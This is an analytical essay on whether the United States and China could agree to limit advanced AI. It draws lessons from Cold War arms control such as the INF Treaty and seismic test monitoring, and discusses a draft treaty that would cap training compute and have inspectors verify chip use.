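People who cite the INF Treaty as a precedent have chosen a case they know succeeded. Many other hopes for arms control failed, and far fewer people remember them. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. A summit in Paris in May 1960 collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane. Between 1977 and 1980 American, British and Soviet negotiators made real progress on a complete ban on nuclear tests but never finished it. The walk in the woods failed in 1982, and Reykjavik also looked like a failure in the week after it ended.

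A sceptic who drew up such a list would also be choosing cases, but in the other direction. Few people in October 1962 would have predicted that the Partial Test Ban Treaty would follow the Cuban missile crisis in less than a year. To count fairly, someone would have to define an opening without looking at what followed, for example as any year in which the two leaders met and issued a joint statement on weapons. They could then count how many openings led to binding limits within five years. The summits of 2026 would qualify, as would those of several years in the 1970s, which resulted in SALT rather than deep cuts.

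Suppose a forecaster thinks that long-shot treaties between hostile powers come about either 5 per cent or 15 per cent of the time, and that the two rates are equally likely. Before looking at any history, she gives an AI treaty a 10 per cent chance. She then learns of the INF Treaty. A treaty like this was three times as likely under the higher rate, so she now puts a 75 per cent chance on that rate, and her forecast rises to 12.5 per cent. If she also learns of nine similar long shots that failed, her forecast falls back to 10.2 per cent.

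The figures are invented, and her forecast would change more if she had started with a wider range of possible rates. But a single famous success among many failures should change a reasonable forecast only a little. As with the forecasts of 1983, it is strong evidence only against a forecast that treated a treaty as nearly impossible.

Given this precedent, the present hostility between Washington and Beijing, including the chip restrictions and the disputes over Taiwan, is far from proof that they will never limit AI together. US-Soviet relations in November 1983 were worse than US-Chinese relations in November 2026, when Trump and Xi hugged at the foot of the aircraft stairs. An analyst who wrote today that China "will not accept" inspections would repeat the error of the Special Estimate of 1988, unless he had much better evidence than the agencies had then.

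The surprise agreement of 1987 does not make an AI treaty likely. Gorbachev's arrival, Soviet willingness to accept larger cuts and missiles that inspectors could count all helped to bring about the INF Treaty, and all three are missing or much weaker in the case of AI.

### Putting numbers and dates on an AI agreement

As in the early 1980s, hardly anyone in the public argument attaches both a probability and a deadline to a forecast, and without them it cannot be given a Brier score. Aschenbrenner's "slim" could mean 2 per cent or 20. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a treaty is necessary and possible, which is compatible with almost any forecast. Rubio called the talks "a work in progress", and Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods but did not say when.

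To do better, a forecaster would first have to separate several outcomes, as with the talks of 1984. Another meeting of the dialogue is likely, since both governments have promised one and it requires little of them. Beijing said in September that it was willing to continue, though Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) adds that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. A more detailed statement on human control of weapons is quite plausible. Binding limits on the most capable systems are less likely.

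One could estimate the chance that a US-China treaty setting those limits will be in force by the end of 2030 by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that both leaders come to want such a treaty in time, a 30 per cent chance that they then agree on terms, and a 70 per cent chance that the Senate then approves it and it takes effect. The result is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 5 per cent. A reasonable person could arrive at 2 or 10 per cent, but defending 0.2 or 50 per cent would take a good deal of confidence.

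Forecasters should also decide in advance what would change their minds. A friendly statement from the next Trump-Xi meeting, due in Miami in mid-December, would deserve only a small adjustment. Ng quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the two sides may begin with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust, so a good meeting may have little to do with AI. An offer to let foreign inspectors into a data centre would be much stronger evidence, as Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection was in 1986. So would an American offer to slow its companies while they were ahead, or a Chinese offer to accept a freeze while China was behind.

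A sudden change of political will would not be enough by itself. If a frightening accident raised the first of the three guesses from 25 to 60 per cent and left the other two unchanged, the chance of a treaty would rise from about 5 to only 13 per cent, because the two sides would still have to agree on terms. When Gorbachev decided in February 1987 that he wanted a missile treaty, an American proposal had been available for more than five years. Leaders negotiating over AI would not have a proposal like that to start from.

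## What can be prepared before leaders want an agreement

When Gorbachev dropped the link to SDI in February 1987, both governments had been studying the zero option for years, but their negotiators still had to write most of the treaty. In a 2016 Brookings history, four participants in the talks describe a full American draft treaty from February 1982. It would have banned intermediate-range missiles worldwide and restricted shorter-range ones. It called for strict verification but gave no details of what inspectors would do. The Soviet delegation rejected it outright. The case for drafting an AI agreement now depends partly on how much early work like this helped later.

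### What the INF negotiators reused

The 1982 draft had no inspection rules, so the treaty's rules could not have come from it. But the final treaty did follow all the principles behind the draft. NATO had decided from the start that limits must be equal, worldwide and verifiable, and must exclude British and French weapons. In the talks of 1981 to 1983, the two delegations had also agreed that a treaty should restrict shorter-range missiles. The two sides reaffirmed this at Reykjavik, according to Staples, so American officials saw it as a step backwards when Gorbachev tried in February 1987 to move those missiles into separate talks.

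SALT II never entered into force, but it was useful too. It defined an intercontinental missile as one with a range above 5,500 km, and the INF Treaty uses the same figure as its upper range limit. The INF negotiators also modelled their commission for settling disputes on the one from SALT.

The American delegation presented a new draft on 4 March 1987, four days after Gorbachev's announcement. It could do so this quickly because Washington had shown its allies an outline on 6 February, while Moscow still insisted on the package. The Soviet draft of 27 April had a similar structure. By 1 June the delegations had a joint text, with brackets around the many passages they disputed. Seven weeks later Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on both classes of missile, and the delegations had to revise the text. The inspection protocol was the longest and most complex part of the treaty. The Americans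 presented their version in September, and the negotiators then worked almost around the clock for two months.

Without the 1982 draft, the treaty would probably have had the same terms and been signed at about the same time. The February 1987 outline may have mattered more, because Reagan had less than two years left in office and a slow start could have delayed the signing into an election year.

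Neither government had inspectors ready. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that both had to create new agencies, and that General Vladimir Medvedev ran the Soviet one. He had been on the Soviet negotiating team for years. The first inspections took place in July 1988, seven months after the INF Treaty was signed. Governments that want an agreement can evidently build institutions quickly, at least when they have experienced people to run them.

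Other drafts were of little use. NATO's *MBFR* (1982), a secret paper on the Vienna talks about armies in Europe, contained a proposed treaty that was complete except for one disputed article. That draft was little help with the CFE Treaty, which limited weapons rather than troops.

### Inspecting military exercises

The Stockholm conference on military exercises opened on 17 January 1984, less than two months after the Soviet walkout in Geneva. For the first eighteen months, delegates argued about its purpose. Moscow wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted specific measures such as advance notice and inspection. In late summer 1986 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection, and the conference reached agreement within weeks.

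From January 1987 every participating government could automatically send observers to the others' large exercises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. Governments also had to announce large exercises 42 days ahead.

Preparation was useful in this case because Moscow could accept existing Western proposals without starting a new negotiation. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) describes the Soviet moves after Gorbachev took office as concessions to those proposals.

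The Stockholm agreement's effect on the INF Treaty is less certain. At Reykjavik, within a month of that agreement, the two sides also accepted on-site inspection of missiles in principle. Stockholm gave Gorbachev a precedent to use with his generals, but the same change of policy probably led to both decisions. The INF negotiators also needed quite different rules, since observing military exercises is little help in checking what leaves a missile factory. Without Stockholm, the INF Treaty would probably still have included inspectors, perhaps after a longer argument in Moscow.

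### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 22 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly monitor each country's nuclear test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran, who made the proposal and led the project, describes it in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987). Within six days Evgeny Velikhov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had his government's approval. The Americans raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station began work on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 km from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The scientists had agreed not to wait for a treaty because they wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to one.

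A treaty of 1974 already limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments had not ratified it. Scientists estimate the size of a test from its seismic waves, using a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + correction

A and B come from past tests of known size. The correction is necessary because hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens the seismic waves, so a Soviet explosion looks larger than an American one of the same size. In 1965, an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska measured 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that American officials used too small a correction for Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

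Stations near the Soviet site could reduce this error. Scientists could use them to record American tests of known size and measure how much the waves weakened on the way. Nearby stations also pick up more types of wave. If one method is accurate to within a factor of two, combining n independent methods of the same quality reduces the factor to 2^(1/√n), which is about 1.5 for three methods. With three methods, a 150-kiloton explosion would usually measure between 100 and 225 kilotons, instead of between 75 and 300 with one.

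Both governments limited the project. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test to seal the instruments, and at first the stations were off about half the time. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned Nevada stations unless they first watched an American test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred rival measuring method. The seismologists had to choose the Nevada sites while in California, using slides, rock samples and maps.

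In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet tests. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme with the Soviet Academy. The Senate approved the 1974 treaty in September 1990. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to stricter limits was American unwillingness to stop testing. Both had a stake, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and van der Vink for the university consortium. But the White House's refusal supports their conclusion, because a government mainly worried about poor data is unlikely to have turned down 12 stations.

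The INF Treaty, START and the CFE Treaty did not limit nuclear tests, so they would have been much the same without the project. The project was more useful as evidence about the Soviet government, because it showed publicly, two months before the Stockholm agreement, that Moscow would let American instruments near one of its most secret sites.

It also shows what contacts between scientists could achieve. Velikhov got approval in six days because he had access to the leadership, and in July he and Cochran spoke to reporters after a meeting with Gorbachev, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. Scientists like him seem to have had less influence than Yakovlev on the decision to drop the link to SDI.

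### When inspection decides the outcome

Bush and Gorbachev needed almost no prepared text for their withdrawals of autumn 1991, because neither asked to inspect the other's.

The test ban talks of 1963 went differently. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sums up the difference between the two sides early that year as the number of on-site inspections each country would allow per year. Khrushchev offered two or three, and the Kennedy administration wanted at least seven. That summer they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which let underground testing continue. Better seismology might have made the number less important, although Soviet fear of spying and opposition in the Senate would have remained.

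Preparation probably matters most when leaders want an agreement that they cannot accept on trust. That describes a ban on advanced AI much better than it describes the withdrawals of 1991.

### A draft treaty for AI

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most detailed draft discussed here. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades.

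The main limit is on training compute, the number of calculations a computer performs to train a model. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

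To enforce the limit, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ training operations a second. At half that speed, 16 would need about four years to reach the upper limit but two weeks to reach the lower one. The rule would keep a secret project small, but somebody could still train a modest model without approval.

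Limits on chips alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, too few for its developer to have to report it. A single invention can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations about sevenfold.

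For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would rely on whistleblowers and spies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

They acknowledge that under the agreement the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the world would lose some benefits of better AI. They also write, "There is not yet political will to implement this agreement." They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones as leaders become more worried.

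### What has been tried

In an August 2025 talk, the draft's lead author called methods for checking what chips are doing "early stage research" (Scher (2025), *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). One method he described is to have chips report their own work, but a government that owned the chips might tamper with them. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs but still let people use finished models. Better ways of training over slow connections might get around this limit. A third method is for inspectors to rerun a sample of the chips' work elsewhere and compare the results.

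The table separates existing practice from what was still only a design in the second half of 2025.

| Part of the draft | Existing practice | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centres | Companies announce the largest ones, and 50,000 chips use as much power as a town | Proving that a rival has declared its smaller ones |
| Tracking new chips | Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips | Recording every chip that leaves the few factories able to make them |
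| Checking how owners use chips | Researchers have studied power use in data centres | Tamper-resistant reporting, slower connections and rerunning samples, all against a government that wants to cheat |
| Restricting research | Governments restrict some nuclear and weapons research | Confirming that another country's AI researchers have stopped |

The Kazakh project started from a much stronger position than AI inspection would, because seismology was already a mature science. The physicists mainly had to put good instruments in the right places. AI inspectors would first have to find a method that works, so years of research before leaders want an agreement could make a real difference.

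### Anticipatory arms control

Another group has begun with meetings rather than a treaty text. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) define anticipatory arms control as seeking restraint before a technology is in military use or has become hard to restrict. In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and weapons laboratories to Pacific Grove, California. The organisers then published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They plan a second conference for April 2027.

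The principles concern nuclear and biological dangers, not AI research in general, and contain no limits that an inspector could check. They cite the Pugwash conferences of scientists as a model. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the need for such a forum. A figure like Velikhov could emerge from such meetings, but only if they include people whom leaders in Beijing and Washington listen to.

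The formal alternatives are weak. Negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deleted every mention of AI from their draft and still failed to agree on a final document. Lamberth and Scharre argued in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI is hard to control, but that practical steps now could improve the chances of later agreements.

### Objections and replies

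Draft agreements on AI go out of date quickly. The institute's draft concentrates on training because it assumes that nobody has yet built a dangerous model, and the security incidents of 2026 make that assumption less safe. Once someone has built one, governments would also have to control how people use it, which Scher and colleagues admit would require more intrusive measures. Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to adjust the numerical limits, and they want few countries on the governing council so that it can change the rules quickly. This would help if a limit became outdated, but not if someone found a new way to build AI with few chips. The INF negotiators also had to revise their joint text after seven weeks, and they still finished on time.

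A text can also preserve bad terms. The head of the American arms control agency wanted a 1974 test limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised it to 150 overnight because the defense secretary insisted. The limit was still 150 in 1990, although more accurate missiles had made very large warheads less important by then. But this is a better reason to avoid haste than to avoid preparation, because Nixon and Brezhnev wanted something to sign at their summit, and officials who had agreed on a number beforehand might have held out for a lower one. A government without a draft may also have to work from its rival's, much as the joint INF text followed the American structure.

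Officials can use technical work to put off a decision. CORRTEX measures an announced explosion through a cable in a nearby hole, so it cannot detect secret tests. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that opponents of a test ban regarded such limitations as "virtues", because work on the method took time away from work on a ban. AI companies or governments that dislike a treaty could likewise keep asking for more verification research. The best safeguard is to agree in advance how accurate a method has to be.

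Some critics oppose AI arms control itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. If they are right, preparation is harmful because it makes a bad agreement easier to reach. But leaders may negotiate whether or not anyone has prepared, as Reagan did at Reykjavik, so a government that fears a bad AI agreement still has good reason to work out beforehand which terms it could accept.

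### Whether a 5 per cent chance is worth preparing for

Preparation can be worth its cost even though leaders may never want an agreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that American and Chinese leaders will want a strict AI agreement in the next ten years. Suppose also that preparation costs $50 million and raises the chance that willing leaders reach a sound agreement from 40 to 50 per cent. Preparation adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a percentage point, to the overall chance of a sound agreement. The money is well spent if such an agreement is worth more than $50 million ÷ 0.005 = $10 billion. Anyone who thinks the agreement would prevent a catastrophe will value it at far more than that.

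The result depends more on the ten-point improvement than on the 5 per cent. If half the work is out of date when the opening comes, the improvement shrinks to five points and the agreement has to be worth $20 billion. If there is also a two-point chance that a premature draft leads to bad terms, and those terms do as much harm as a sound agreement would do good, the net improvement is three points and the required value is about $33 billion. If that risk is five points or more, preparation is not worth paying for, however valuable a sound agreement would be. Nor is it worth paying for if leaders would do equally well without it, as in 1991.

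These calculations favour work that takes years and is unlikely to lock in bad terms. The INF negotiators wrote their inspection rules in months, so drafting a complete AI treaty is probably less urgent than developing reliable ways to check chips and training people in both countries to use them. American and Chinese engineers could start by testing a few methods on a small group of chips in one data centre in each country, even with no treaty in prospect. Like the Kazakh stations, such a trial would also show how much access each government was willing to give.
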